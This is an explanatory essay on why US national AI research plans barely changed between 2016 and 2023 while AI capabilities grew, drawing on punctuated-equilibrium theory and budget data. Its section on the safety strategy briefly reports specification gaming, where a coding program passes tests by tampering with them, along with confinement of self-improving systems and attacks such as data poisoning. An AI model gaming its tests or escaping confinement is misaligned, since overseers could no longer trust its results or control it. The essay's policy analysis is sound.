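# Why national AI research plans barely change as frontier capabilities jump

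## What a national AI research plan is and what following capabilities would mean

A national AI research plan is a government document that sets priorities for publicly funded research on artificial intelligence (AI) and guides the agencies that pay for it. It provides no money itself. The United States published its first plan in 2016, China published one in 2017, and many other governments have published plans since.

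The American plan has barely changed. It began with seven strategies, added an eighth on partnerships with industry in 2019 and a ninth on international collaboration in 2023, and otherwise kept nearly the same headings. AI changed much more between plans. Seven months before the first plan, the AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, but it could do nothing else. Four months before the second, OpenAI's language model GPT-2 could plausibly continue a text for a few paragraphs. Two months before the third, OpenAI released GPT-4, which could write working computer code and answer exam questions in law and medicine.

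Frontier capabilities, meaning what the most advanced models of the time can do, had advanced a long way while the list of strategies grew by two lines. The government may have been slow, or the list may have been so broad that nothing could make it obsolete. Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2023) observed in *Artificial intelligence research strategy of the United States* that the strategies cover the whole field and do not single out particular research challenges. A heading such as "ensure the safety and security of AI systems" applies as well to a Go program as to GPT-4. Telling the two explanations apart requires tracing a priority from the plan to the spending on it.

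### From plan to grant

In the United States that route has six links, and the early ones only advise.

The White House coordinates science policy across agencies through the National Science and Technology Council, whose committees write the national AI research plan. The Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) says its purpose is to "coordinate and focus federal R&D investments". An agency that neglects one of the plan's strategies faces no set penalty.

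The next step is a yearly memo on research priorities, which the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of Management and Budget, which assembles the president's budget, send jointly to the heads of agencies. It usually goes out in August, while agencies are drafting their budget proposals, according to *White House Issues FY27 Science and Technology Priorities* (FABBS, 2025), published by a federation of behavioural and brain science societies. The directors of the two offices signed the latest memo, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), on July 21, 2026. It lists priorities for agencies "to consider, as appropriate", and gives one firm order: every agency with at least $3 billion a year for research must submit an action plan within 90 days. These plans cover how agencies fund science (longer grants, faster grants, prizes, recruitment)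 and expressly exclude budget questions, so the order has almost no bearing on which subjects get money.

The advice still matters because the budget office that co-signs the memo also reviews each agency's proposal. That review produces the third link, the president's budget request to Congress. Boston University (2025), in *Federal Government Releases Fiscal Year 2027 Research Priorities*, described the memo as a forecast of what the next request will contain. Congress can give an agency more or less than the president requests.

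Appropriation, the fourth link, is the first to legally limit spending. Congress passes an act that gives each agency a sum for a stated purpose, and the agency may not exceed that sum or spend it on something else. The purposes are usually broad, so a science agency's budget line for "research" rarely specifies how much goes to robot vision and how much to making language models reliable. Agency staff make most of those choices at the fifth link, when they design programmes and invite proposals on particular topics. The sixth link is the grant, a binding agreement that commits the agency to a project, often for several years.

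The July 2026 memo concerns fiscal year 2028, which begins on October 1, 2027, so it cannot affect spending until more than fourteen months after it was issued. Congress often fails to pass spending bills by October 1, and agencies then operate under stopgap laws that mostly hold spending at the previous year's level and block new programmes. Britain and China use different offices for each step than the United States does, but they also name priorities and fund them separately.

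### Wording, money and programmes

Three things can therefore move or stay still, and they needn't move together: the wording of a plan, the money, and the programmes underneath.

Wording is the easiest thing to change. NITRD, the US programme that coordinates federal computing research and reports its budget to Congress each year, runs an AI working group that spans 32 agencies. The group was formed in 2018 and is now called "Super Intelligence R&D", but its coordinating job is the same. The yearly White House memo on research priorities changes more easily than the plan. Axios reported in *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025) that AI and quantum computing led the list for fiscal 2027. A year later, Kratsios and Vought opened the memo with basic research in the physical sciences and engineering, and treated AI mainly as an instrument for other sciences. They did not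 list a priority for AI safety research, which aims to make AI systems reliable, understandable and controllable, and to measure their dangers.

Funding can change while a plan's wording stays the same, as when Congress votes more money for an existing heading. Programmes can change even when funding and wording barely do. A government may set up a new institute beside its old research councils and leave the councils as they were, a pattern political scientists call layering. Someone who read only the plans would miss this.

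### What there was to follow

The plans and budgets of the past decade can be compared with these advances. The last column gives the length of task that models could complete, a measure explained below.

| Date | Advance | Task length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beats the Go champion Lee Sedol | none; it only plays Go |
| May 2020 | GPT-3, a language model that picks up new tasks from a few examples | 9 seconds |
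| November 2022 | ChatGPT brings a conversational model to the general public | 36 seconds |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | about 4 minutes |
| September 2024 to 2025 | Reasoning models, which work through long intermediate steps before answering | about 2¼ hours (GPT-5, August 2025) |
| 2026 | Agents that carry out long tasks on their own; AI proofs of long-open mathematical problems | about 12 hours in February, a working week by November |

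The task lengths come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) proposed the unit, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR sets out the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, times them on self-contained tasks, and averages the times of the successful attempts. It then runs a model six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the model's horizon, the fitted chance of success is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The horizon measures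 the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, which it usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

METR estimated GPT-2's time horizon at two seconds, so the horizon grew more than a hundredfold between the 2019 and 2023 editions of the American plan. The plan gained one strategy over the same period.

The latest figures are the least certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, the 12-hour model. The interval is wide because few tasks in the set were long enough to test the model. In November 2026 METR published a new round with longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), METR found that recent models finish tasks that take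 people about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

The unit isn't even, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses 228 tasks and 26 models and finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This makes progress around the GPT-4 period look somewhat less impressive. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10 percent under every variation tested, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. These problems hardly affect the comparison with research plans, which is between a hundredfold change and a single added line.

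Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, raises an important objection. He compared projections from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use on their own staff's work. At an 80 percent success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's, and OpenAI's grew far more slowly from June to October than the projections implied. METR's own tests also support the objection for work that calls for judgement. When it had models design AI evaluations for its researchers to use, none was good enough. An official who judged AI by what it did in ordinary offices would have seen slower change than the chart shows. That partly excuses a slow plan, but it is hard to excuse slowness over the whole period from AlphaGo to the agents of 2026 on those grounds.

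METR introduced the measure in March 2025 and worked out most of this history after the fact, so nobody drafting the 2019 or 2023 plan had the chart. But the government did have a standing group of experts, the National Science and Technology Council's subcommittee on machine learning, whose job includes watching for "important technology milestones" in government, in industry and abroad.

### Tracking or bursts

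There are two main accounts of how governments respond to this kind of change. In the first, called tracking, priorities or budgets shift roughly in step with advances in capability, a budget cycle or two later. In the second, which political scientists call punctuated equilibrium, policy stays nearly the same for long periods and then changes in short bursts.

| | If governments track | If governments move in bursts |
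| --- | --- | --- |
| Wording | Each edition of a plan replaces or reorders some items to suit recent advances | Editions repeat one another for years, then one breaks sharply with the last |
| Money | Shares shift a little in most years, and more after bigger advances | Shares hardly shift in most years and leap in a few |
| Programmes | Agencies open and close programmes within a year or two of each advance | New programmes arrive in clusters after an alarm or a change of government, often beside old ones that carry on |

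Wording is the weakest test of the three because plans come out only every three or four years, and the United States has published just three editions. Even if the writers follow the field closely, the wording can change only when a new one comes out. Budgets come out every year, so they give many more chances to see a pattern.

Some advances were also public spectacles, so a shift in funding after ChatGPT would fit both accounts. Quieter advances distinguish them better. GPT-3 impressed specialists but drew little public attention, so a shift in priorities soon after it would be evidence for tracking. A shift after an accident or scandal, without an advance in the technology, would be evidence for bursts.

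A plan can also track capabilities without directing more money to whatever has just improved. The council wrote in the 2023 plan that federal research should address problems "that other sectors will not address on their own", and Kratsios and Vought likewise want to avoid crowding fields where private capital is plentiful. When companies advance quickly in language models, a government following this principle might sensibly spend less on building them and more on something companies neglect. Evidence of tracking is therefore a change in priorities that follows the advances, whether toward or away from the areas that improved. An unchanged list could reflect a sound judgement that public research has the same job as before, but then the writers should have considered the new advances and explained why.

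Friction is the set of rules, habits and limits of attention that delay a government's response to new information. The 2023 plan faced a lot of it. NITRD's record shows that the government asked the public for comments in February 2022 and had received them by the end of March. The plan appeared in May 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out in between, and the plan addresses the risks of generative AI within its first strategy, without a new heading.

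A focusing event is a sudden, rare, and harmful or alarming event that the public and officials learn of at about the same time. Such an event can overcome friction. AlphaGo's victory was sudden and public, but how alarming it was depended on the country.

A reordering means that a goal's share of public AI research money at least doubles within two budget years, or that a plan moves the goal to the top of its list. If AI safety research receives 2 percent of a country's public AI research money, for example, its share would have to reach 4 percent two budgets later. If the legislature doubled the whole AI budget and every goal kept its share, safety researchers would have twice the money, but this would not count as a reordering. The doubling threshold is a convention that keeps every small increase from counting as a large change. It is easier for small goals to meet, since a rise from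 half a percent to one percent qualifies even though 99 percent of the money still goes elsewhere. Moving to the top of the list is harder. Safety and security, for example, stood fourth of nine on the American list in 2023.

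## Why government priorities often move in bursts

The term "punctuated equilibrium" comes from palaeontology. In 1972 Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould argued that most species appear abruptly in the fossil record and then hardly change until they die out. The American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones applied the term to public policy in a 1991 article and a 1993 book, *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*. They wanted one explanation for both stability and sudden change, because earlier theories had mostly explained stability and treated sudden change as an exception.

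### Insiders, images and venues

The explanation starts with limited attention. The economist Herbert Simon argued that people decide with limited information and can consciously attend to only one thing at a time. Government leaders face nearly the same limit. A president or a legislature can deal with a few big issues at once and must leave thousands of others to specialists. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, describe small circles of agency officials, committee members and interest groups that each handle their own issues in parallel, mostly out of public view, and adjust policy in small steps. Cairney (2011), in the textbook chapter *Punctuated Equilibrium*, writes that attending to one issue means ignoring ninety-nine others.

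Sometimes one interest dominates such a circle, which political scientists call a policy monopoly. A monopoly needs rules that give certain people control over decisions. It also needs a favourable policy image, meaning a common understanding of what the issue is about. The image justifies the policy and keeps outsiders away, since few people will want to join in if they believe the problem is solved or that what remains is dull and technical. When someone does press for change, the insiders push back and policy returns to about where it was. This is negative feedback, as in a thermostat.

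American nuclear power went through the whole sequence. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the proposal for their book, Baumgartner and Jones recalled that Americans in 1955 expected atomic electricity to be "too cheap to meter", and two decades later were just as sure it was dangerous. Cairney describes how this change happened. Post-war enthusiasm let the government leave the details to the Atomic Energy Commission, the industry and certain congressional committees. From the late 1960s, environmentalists, local activists and some nuclear scientists raised safety concerns at public hearings on reactor licences. In the 1970s, critical press articles began to outnumber favourable ones, and more congressional committees took up the issue. Courts applied a 1969 environmental law retrospectively to licences, and state and local governments used planning laws to delay construction.

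Each of these moves took the issue to a new venue, a body with the authority to decide it. People who lose in one venue have a reason to look for a more favorable one, and a new venue brings in people who see the issue differently and draw still more attention to it. Each change then makes further change more likely, a process called positive feedback. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant fixed the new image in the public mind. But by Cairney's account companies had commissioned their last new plant for decades in 1977, so the collapse was already well under way when the accident happened.

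Federal spending on crime followed a similar course. Until the late 1960s, Washington left crime mostly to the states. Then, as riots swept the cities, three measures of attention peaked together: press coverage of crime, the proportion of Americans who called it the country's most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings on it. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues don't try to say which of these measures caused the others, because each reinforced the rest. Crime was rising too, but federal spending rose suddenly, after years in which Washington had done little.

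The length of a "burst" varies widely in these histories. The nuclear reversal took about a decade, and the tobacco industry's monopoly eroded from the 1950s until the 2000s. Gould had the same difficulty defining a burst in the fossil record and, as Shockley (2017) recounts in *Policy Entrepreneurship and Policy Change*, answered that a punctuation is short relative to the stability that follows it. That standard is reasonable for species, or for seventy years of nuclear policy. But national AI research plans have existed for only about ten years, so a period of little change could be the start of a long equilibrium or a brief pause in a field that hasn't settled yet.

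Another reason AI policy fits the theory imperfectly is that the field is new. In the classic cases, insiders had decades of practice at keeping others out. In a new field, people still disagree about what the problem is and which bodies should handle it, so insiders have less of a monopoly and priorities should be easier to change. If a plan in such a field stays the same anyway, entrenched insiders are probably not the main reason.

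### Friction and the error that builds up

Baumgartner and Jones later developed a broader theory that does not depend on a policy monopoly. In *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (2005), they conceded that their original theory explained change in particular policy fields but was not a complete model of how governments choose. Their new model, set out at book length in *The Politics of Attention* (2005), is based on what they call disproportionate information processing, meaning that governments respond too little to most signals about the world and too much to a few.

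Friction causes the under-reaction, and it has two sources. First, officials have limited attention, which they must use to notice a signal, work out what it means and devise a response. Second, institutions make policy hard to change, for example through the large majorities that American law-making often requires. While friction holds back a response, the gap between current policy and the policy that would fit the signals, called the unaddressed error, keeps growing. Eventually the gap becomes large enough to overcome the friction, and policy changes abruptly.

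Suppose a problem grows by 10 units every year. A government without friction would expand its policy response by 10 units each year. Another government does nothing until the gap between problem and policy exceeds 90 units, then closes the whole gap at once.

| Year | Size of the problem | Policy | Gap that remains | Change in policy that year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
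| 5 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 9 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 11 | 110 | 100 | 10 | 0 |

Over the first ten years the two governments make the same total change, but the second is behind for nine of them, and its year-end gap averages 45 units over the decade. The problem grows by 10 units in year ten, just as it did in each earlier year, so a historian who looked for the cause of the jump in that year's news would find nothing or seize on a coincidence. Baumgartner and colleagues compare this to slowly dropping grains of sand on a pile, which occasionally sets off a landslide even though no grain is larger than the rest.

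Kurtosis measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from extreme values. It is the average of each value's distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations and raised to the fourth power. In the toy example, the ten yearly changes have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30. The jump of 100 lies three standard deviations above the mean, and three to the fourth power is 81. Each of the nine quiet years lies a third of a standard deviation below the mean and adds only 1/81. The kurtosis is therefore (81 + 9 × 1/81) / 10, or about 8.1, compared with 3 for a normal distribution (the bell curve).

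Kurtosis rises with friction. A government that acts when the gap exceeds 40 moves by 50 units every five years, and its changes have a kurtosis of 3.25. A government that waits for a gap above 190 moves by 200 units every 20 years, and its changes have a kurtosis of about 18. Political scientists therefore read high kurtosis in actual budget changes as a sign of friction.

AI progress has been closer to repeated doubling than to steady growth. Suppose the problem starts at 1 unit and doubles every year, and the government still waits for a gap above 90. It first acts in year seven, when the problem reaches 128. In year eight the problem reaches 256 and the gap is 128, so the government has to act again, as it does every year afterwards. A fixed threshold therefore can't delay action for long when the problem grows exponentially. The American plan gained one strategy while METR's time horizon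 grew more than a hundredfold. If friction explains why the plan changed so little, then either the threshold rose too or the signal that reached officials grew much more slowly than METR's measure. The second possibility is plausible, because progress looked much slower in ordinary office work.

Friction is also different from bureaucracy. Baumgartner and colleagues review a study of Texas school districts which found that more bureaucratic districts adjusted their spending to their finances better than less bureaucratic ones, presumably because they had staff to collect and interpret information. Another study they review found smaller budget jumps in American states with stronger governors. A government with a standing committee of AI experts might therefore adjust more smoothly than one without.

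### What yearly budgets look like

According to incrementalism, the older theory of budgeting, this year's budget is last year's plus or minus a fair share. When Otto Davis, Michael Dempster and Aaron Wildavsky tested the theory on American agency budgets in 1966, they found mostly small adjustments but also some abrupt shifts, which they left out of their model.

Those shifts are central to Jones and Baumgartner's account. If a government weighed many separate signals and adjusted in proportion to each, the adjustments would mostly be small, would partly cancel out, and would add up to something like a normal distribution. Friction should instead produce more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones, and more very large ones ("fat tails") than a normal distribution. The shortage of moderate changes matters most for distinguishing bursts from tracking, because a government that tracked its problems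 would often make moderate changes.

To test this, Baumgartner and colleagues rebuilt the federal budget from 1947 to 2003, adjusted for inflation. They used budget authority, the sum Congress allows an agency to commit, because spending can lag a decision by several years. They took the budget office's 76 categories of federal activity, dropped 16 that are mainly financial, and calculated the yearly percentage change in each of the other 60, which gave about 3,300 changes. Cairney reports that the most common change was a real rise of about 4 percent. He would expect a normal distribution of that size to produce 15 to 20 outliers of any kind, but Jones and Baumgartner counted 75 increases of more than 160 percent alone. The distribution had the same shape whether the researchers plotted percentages, absolute amounts or logarithms.

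Budgets move in bursts in other countries too, not only in the United States, where many bodies can each block a change. In *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009), Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues compared the United States with Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Belgium and Denmark. They found many tiny budget changes and a few huge ones in both parliamentary and presidential systems, and at different levels of government. Local governments had milder jumps than national ones, and in most countries increases were more concentrated in large jumps than cuts were. The size of the jumps varied with each country's formal institutions.

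The "law" of the title is a power function. The share of changes larger than *x* is proportional to *x* raised to a negative exponent, and the closer that exponent is to zero, the fatter the tail. With an exponent of −2, changes above 40 percent are a quarter as common as changes above 20 percent. In a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 percent, they would be about one seven-hundredth as common. Estimates of how rare a doubling is therefore depend on the exact shape of the distribution.

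But the exact shape of the distribution is the least certain part of the result. Researchers usually test for a power function by checking whether the data form a straight line on logarithmic scales, but other fat-tailed distributions can look nearly straight too. Jones and Christian Breunig, who co-wrote the 2009 paper, published a note of caution about the method with Matthias Fatke in 2020, which PoliSciData summarises in *Why Log-Log Plots Mislead*. Many studies also use L-kurtosis, a version of kurtosis that a few extreme values distort less, and Workman and Thomas (2024) report ample recent debate over whether it suits the features that matter to the theory. The budgets still don't follow a bell curve, but a fitted line is not a reliable way to estimate the odds of a particular jump.

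A more basic worry is that fat tails can have causes other than friction, such as sudden changes in the world. Even a government that responded promptly and in full to every war, epidemic and recession would make a few enormous budget changes, so the distribution of its budget changes would have high kurtosis.

Comparing stages of government gives the best answer to the claim that bursts simply reflect sudden changes in the world. If friction matters, jumps should get more extreme as a decision moves from the first signal to the final budget, since each stage adds obstacles. Jones, Tracy Sulkin and Heather Larsen tested this in 2003 on 15 American data series, including stock market returns, election results, congressional hearings, laws and budgets. As Beyer, Breunig and Radojevic (2018) recount in *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory*, every series had some punctuation, and it was more severe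 where collective action was harder. Baumgartner (2009) and several co-authors found the same ordering in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. Sudden changes in the world can't easily explain this ordering, because hearings and budgets respond to the same world. James True also found that domestic politics influenced American defence spending more than the dissolution of the Soviet Union did, so in at least one case the size of the signal clearly did not determine the size of the response.

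Pooling different kinds of spending can also create fat tails, even if no budget line ever jumps. Suppose nine lines vary from year to year on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 percent, and a tenth, perhaps disaster relief, varies on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 percent. The kurtosis of all ten together is about 25, higher than in any version of the toy example. Real categories differ a great deal in how much they vary, in both Denmark and the United States. The pooled charts therefore can't establish that any particular line goes through long calm and sudden change. Establishing that requires a history of the line itself, like the history of crime spending.

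A third problem is that budget offices redraw their categories. If officials move a programme from one heading to another, spending appears to jump under one and fall under the other, even though every researcher gets the same money as before. A fashionable heading such as AI is especially prone to this, since agencies can relabel work they already fund. Baumgartner and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by using the original budget documents to sort old spending into current categories. This accounts for changes in the official classification but can't catch every relabelling within an agency.

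Percentage changes also exaggerate shifts in small budget lines, as does counting any doubling as a reordering of priorities. The theory implies that detailed categories should jump more than broad ones, because specialists' decisions rarely spread upwards, and the American data show this pattern. But simple arithmetic would produce much the same result, so a doubling of funding for a small research goal is weak evidence by itself that a government has changed its priorities.

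Even with these caveats, the budget studies are good evidence that spending usually stays close to the previous year's figure and occasionally jumps, but weaker evidence about why. They mostly cover Western democracies, which publish long budget series, although Workman and Thomas cite work that finds the same pattern in authoritarian regimes.

### Windows and focusing events

Punctuated equilibrium theory predicts the pattern of policy changes much better than their timing. Its founders acknowledge that "we cannot foresee the timing or the outcomes of the punctuations". They compare budget changes to earthquakes, because seismologists can estimate how often large ones strike a region but can't predict the day. Shockley argues that the theory describes how policy changes but not what causes the change, just as Gould's theory described the appearance of species without proposing a new genetic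 mechanism. He would fill the gap with policy entrepreneurs, people who invest their time and resources in promoting a particular policy.

This criticism is fair to the early work but less so to the later work. Researchers proposed friction as a cause, which implied an ordering of hearings, laws and budgets that they then found. But the theory is compatible with nearly any outcome for one goal in one country's research plan over the next five years. Beyer and colleagues describe the field as still somewhat vague about where shifts of attention come from, and most of its researchers borrow their answer from John Kingdon.

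Kingdon, an American political scientist, proposed in 1984 that three largely independent streams run through government. In the problem stream, people come to recognise a condition as a problem that government should address. In the policy stream, experts develop and refine proposals, often for years before anybody in power asks for them. In the politics stream, elections, interest groups and the public mood change what politicians are willing to do. When the streams meet, a policy window opens briefly. A crisis can open one, and so can a policy entrepreneur who brings a ready proposal to a receptive politician.

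A research plan that directs no money can still matter, because it keeps a worked-out proposal in the policy stream. If an alarm comes, officials will have little time to develop a new proposal and will probably use one that already exists.

*From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews four decades of work on the three-streams idea. One criticism it covers is that the idea is so flexible that researchers struggle to test it or compare cases with it, because almost any reform looks afterwards like three streams meeting. Paul Cairney and Nikolaos Zahariadis responded in 2016 with conditions that researchers could check beforehand, such as whether an indicator has suddenly changed, whether a proposal is technically feasible and affordable, and whether organised opposition is weak. These conditions help, but someone still has to judge how much each one matters.

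Kingdon's original account stopped when an issue reached the agenda. Nicole Herweg and her co-authors divided his policy window into an agenda window, which produces a proposal, and a later decision window, which determines whether government adopts it. Party numbers and vetoes matter in the second window. The division matters for research funding because a new heading in a plan needs only the agenda window, while new money also has to get through the budget office and Congress. Attention may not carry over from one window to the other, and it can be selective from the start. Daniel Schiff found that public discussion of AI influenced lawmakers' attention to its economics but not to its ethics.

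Focusing events are the most visible way a window opens, and the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied them most closely. His cases included hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. He found that many disasters change little. According to Signé, the effect depends on whether the public already cares about the field, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether organised groups are ready to use the event. A community of seismologists and engineers used each earthquake to argue for better research and building standards. Hurricanes had no comparable group for a long time, and Congress mostly paid for relief after each one.

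Events sometimes matter more than elections. Peter John found that media coverage and events explained big changes in English urban budgets better than changes of the party in power. In Belgium, a police failure in the case of the child murderer Marc Dutroux disrupted a system that the parties normally control. In both countries, the events reached people who could act on them. An AI accident would more closely resemble the hurricanes if it alarmed the public but safety researchers had no costed proposal or no allies in the budget process.

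Windows also close quickly. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that the public first discovers a problem with alarm and hopes for a quick solution, then realises what a solution would cost, and then moves on to something else. Focusing events can still have lasting effects because officials often create new organisations while the public is paying attention. Cairney notes that these organisations outlast the public's interest. They keep their staff and budget line, and start to acquire insiders of their own.

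## The United States, 2016 to 2023: three plans with nearly the same list

The American plan has had three editions, in October 2016, June 2019 and May 2023, so readers can compare the texts and look for the long period of stability that Baumgartner and Jones would expect. Officials from about a dozen agencies wrote the first edition, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), which had seven strategies. The National Science and Technology Council (2019) reissued it under the same title with an eighth strategy, and added a ninth in 2023.

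| | Strategy | First edition | Wording since then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Make long-term investments in AI research | 2016 | "fundamental and responsible AI research" from 2023 |
| 2 | Develop effective methods for human-AI collaboration | 2016 | same |
| 3 | Understand and address the ethical, legal, and societal implications of AI | 2016 | same |
| 4 | Ensure the safety and security of AI systems | 2016 | same |
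| 5 | Develop shared public datasets and environments for AI training and testing | 2016 | same |
| 6 | Measure and evaluate AI technologies through standards and benchmarks | 2016 | "AI systems" from 2023 |
| 7 | Better understand the national AI R&D workforce needs | 2016 | same |
| 8 | Expand public-private partnerships to accelerate advances in AI | 2019 | same |
| 9 | Establish a principled and coordinated approach to international collaboration in AI research | 2023 | new |

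The 2019 and 2023 plans kept every earlier heading in the same order. According to the 2023 plan, the 2019 strategies "were broadly determined to be valid going forward".

The order of the list matters less than it seems to, because the 2016 and 2019 plans both include a caption stating that the ordering "does not indicate a priority of importance". Safety was therefore never officially ranked fourth, and moving it to the top would have been a smaller change than ranking the goals at all.

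The eighth strategy is the best evidence in the list that officials were responding to the field. Many people who commented on the 2016 plan wanted the government to work more closely with companies because private AI research was growing fast. But that growth was a change in who was doing the research, and only indirectly a change in what AI could do. The council had already mentioned cooperation with allies in a list of challenges in 2019, and made it the ninth strategy in 2023.

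### Safety and security under one title

Most of the change happened below the headings, and Strategy 4 is the clearest case.

The 2016 plan gave four reasons why AI systems are hard to make safe. Engineers can't test every situation a system might meet. A system that keeps learning after release may behave in ways nobody predicted. Human goals are hard to translate into computer instructions, so a programmer may write down a goal they didn't mean. Users respond to a system in different ways, which affects how safely it works. The plan called for research under five subheadings: explainability, trust, verification, protection against attack, and "long-term AI safety and value-alignment".

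That last subheading covers a single paragraph, but a specific one. It concerns "recursive self-improvement", meaning software that substantially rewrites itself. The council wanted research on four things:

- designs that check whether a system still behaves as its makers intended
- confinement, or ways to stop a system from getting out while people are still evaluating it
- value learning, in which a system infers what its users want
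- value frameworks that provably survive self-modification

This was close to what the small AI safety field was proposing. The plan cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, along with three other papers on AI risk and safety.

The 2019 update left all of this in place. It put new material in a shaded box at the top of each strategy, reprinted the 2016 text underneath, and noted that some of the older details might be out of date. One outdated detail is the description of the Cyber Grand Challenge, an automated hacking and defence contest run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, as a "recent example". By 2019 the footnote's web address led to an archive.

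The new box on safety is mostly about attacks. Since 2016 researchers had learned more about how to fool a trained model with doctored inputs, corrupt it by tampering with its training data, and extract private information from it. The council admitted that solutions "remain elusive". It also asked for methods of containing AI that would scale with the technology's capability, going a little further than the 2016 text. A list beside the box records programmes that agencies had already started. IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, had announced two on AI security in December 2018, and DARPA had announced another in February 2019.

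The 2023 plan finally rewrote the strategy, replacing its five subheadings with two, "Building Safe AI" and "Securing AI". The new text centred on how much testing is enough before release when a system's outputs vary and nobody can fully explain them. It called for tests that keep up with larger models, mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification, and red teaming, in which trusted people attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also described developers' dependence everywhere on the same few software tools as a risk.

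Long-term safety still got one paragraph. The National Science and Technology Council now named "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence, a danger that no earlier version of Strategy 4 had described in those terms. It added specification gaming, in which a system meets its numerical targets without doing the task, as when a coding program learns to pass tests by tampering with them. The council called these risks hard to quantify and asked for "additional research", but it dropped the four research topics from 2016. The closest remaining item in the strategy is a mention of metrics for "goal alignment" in a list of open security problems.

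The 2023 plan warned of the risk in starker terms than before but was vaguer about the research it wanted. An agency official could fairly easily have turned "confinement strategies" into a call for proposals, and the 2023 paragraph offers much less to work with. The new requests on testing were probably more useful, though, for the models people were using in 2023 than provable value frameworks would have been. GPT-4 came out two months before the plan and may have prompted the mention of existential risk, but this is a guess, since the plan doesn't explain the addition.

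### General AI and language models

The plans' treatment of general AI and of language changed more visibly, though mostly outside Strategy 4.

| Edition | General AI | Language |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | "little progress"; virtually all gains so far are in narrow systems | Researchers should build systems that can converse in real time and cope with noise, accents and children's speech |
| 2019 | A long-term goal that needs parallel, sustained effort; most current progress is still on specialised tasks | The 2016 passage again, four months after GPT-2 |
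| 2023 | A "vision" that research is moving toward, with foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many uses) as one development in that direction | GPT-4 by name, with calls for research on invented answers, bias, attacks, privacy and explanation |

The 2023 column shows a quick but small response to an advance in capabilities. Strategy 1 has ten subheadings in that edition, and six match the 2019 subheadings word for word. The 2023 plan merged the old subheadings on general-purpose AI and on scalable systems, dropped one on "human-like AI", and added others on federated learning (which trains a shared model without pooling the data), simulations and sustainable computing. GPT-4 and related models got one paragraph of their own, as did digital twins, which are computer replicas of physical objects such as aircraft.

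Some updates just change a phrase. The 2016 plan calls for theory to explain why AI techniques, "especially machine learning", work so well in practice. The 2023 version of the passage calls for explaining how some techniques work, "especially generative AI". The next sentence, about the lack of a unified theory, barely changes.

### How officials revised the plan

The first edition took just over five months. The White House announced the effort on May 3, 2016, the task force received its instructions on June 15, and the plan came out on October 13. Later editions took longer, although most of the text already existed.

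For the 2019 edition, a committee of agency heads began by asking the public for comments. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on Update to the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research* (2018) listed the seven strategies, asked whether officials should revise the plan and, if so, how, and invited suggestions for the "addition, removal, or modification of strategic aims". People had 30 days to submit up to ten pages. Nearly 50 responded, and according to NITRD they came from industry, academia and the private sector. Agencies that fund or do AI research reviewed the plan separately. Three committees of federal officials then read the results and reported "no calls to remove" any strategy. The trade publication MeriTalk (2019) reported that the update "largely maintains" the original.

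The next revision was made on a schedule, not in response to an event. The White House science office called it a "Congressionally mandated 2022 Strategic Plan" in a notice shared by the Computing Community Consortium (2022), which represents computing researchers. In NITRD's *Request for Information to the Update of the National Artificial Intelligence Research* (2022), officials no longer asked whether to revise the plan, only how. They also held two four-hour online sessions, described in NITRD's *Listening Sessions on the National AI R&D Strategic Plan* (2022), where anyone who registered could speak for three minutes. They received more than 60 responses. A team of 27 people from 14 agencies and offices, four of whom had helped with the 2016 plan, then combined old text with new. The process took fifteen months, compared with nine for the 2019 edition.

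The procedure makes it much easier to add strategies than to remove or reorder them, though officials can do all three. The 2018 notice invited people to suggest removals.

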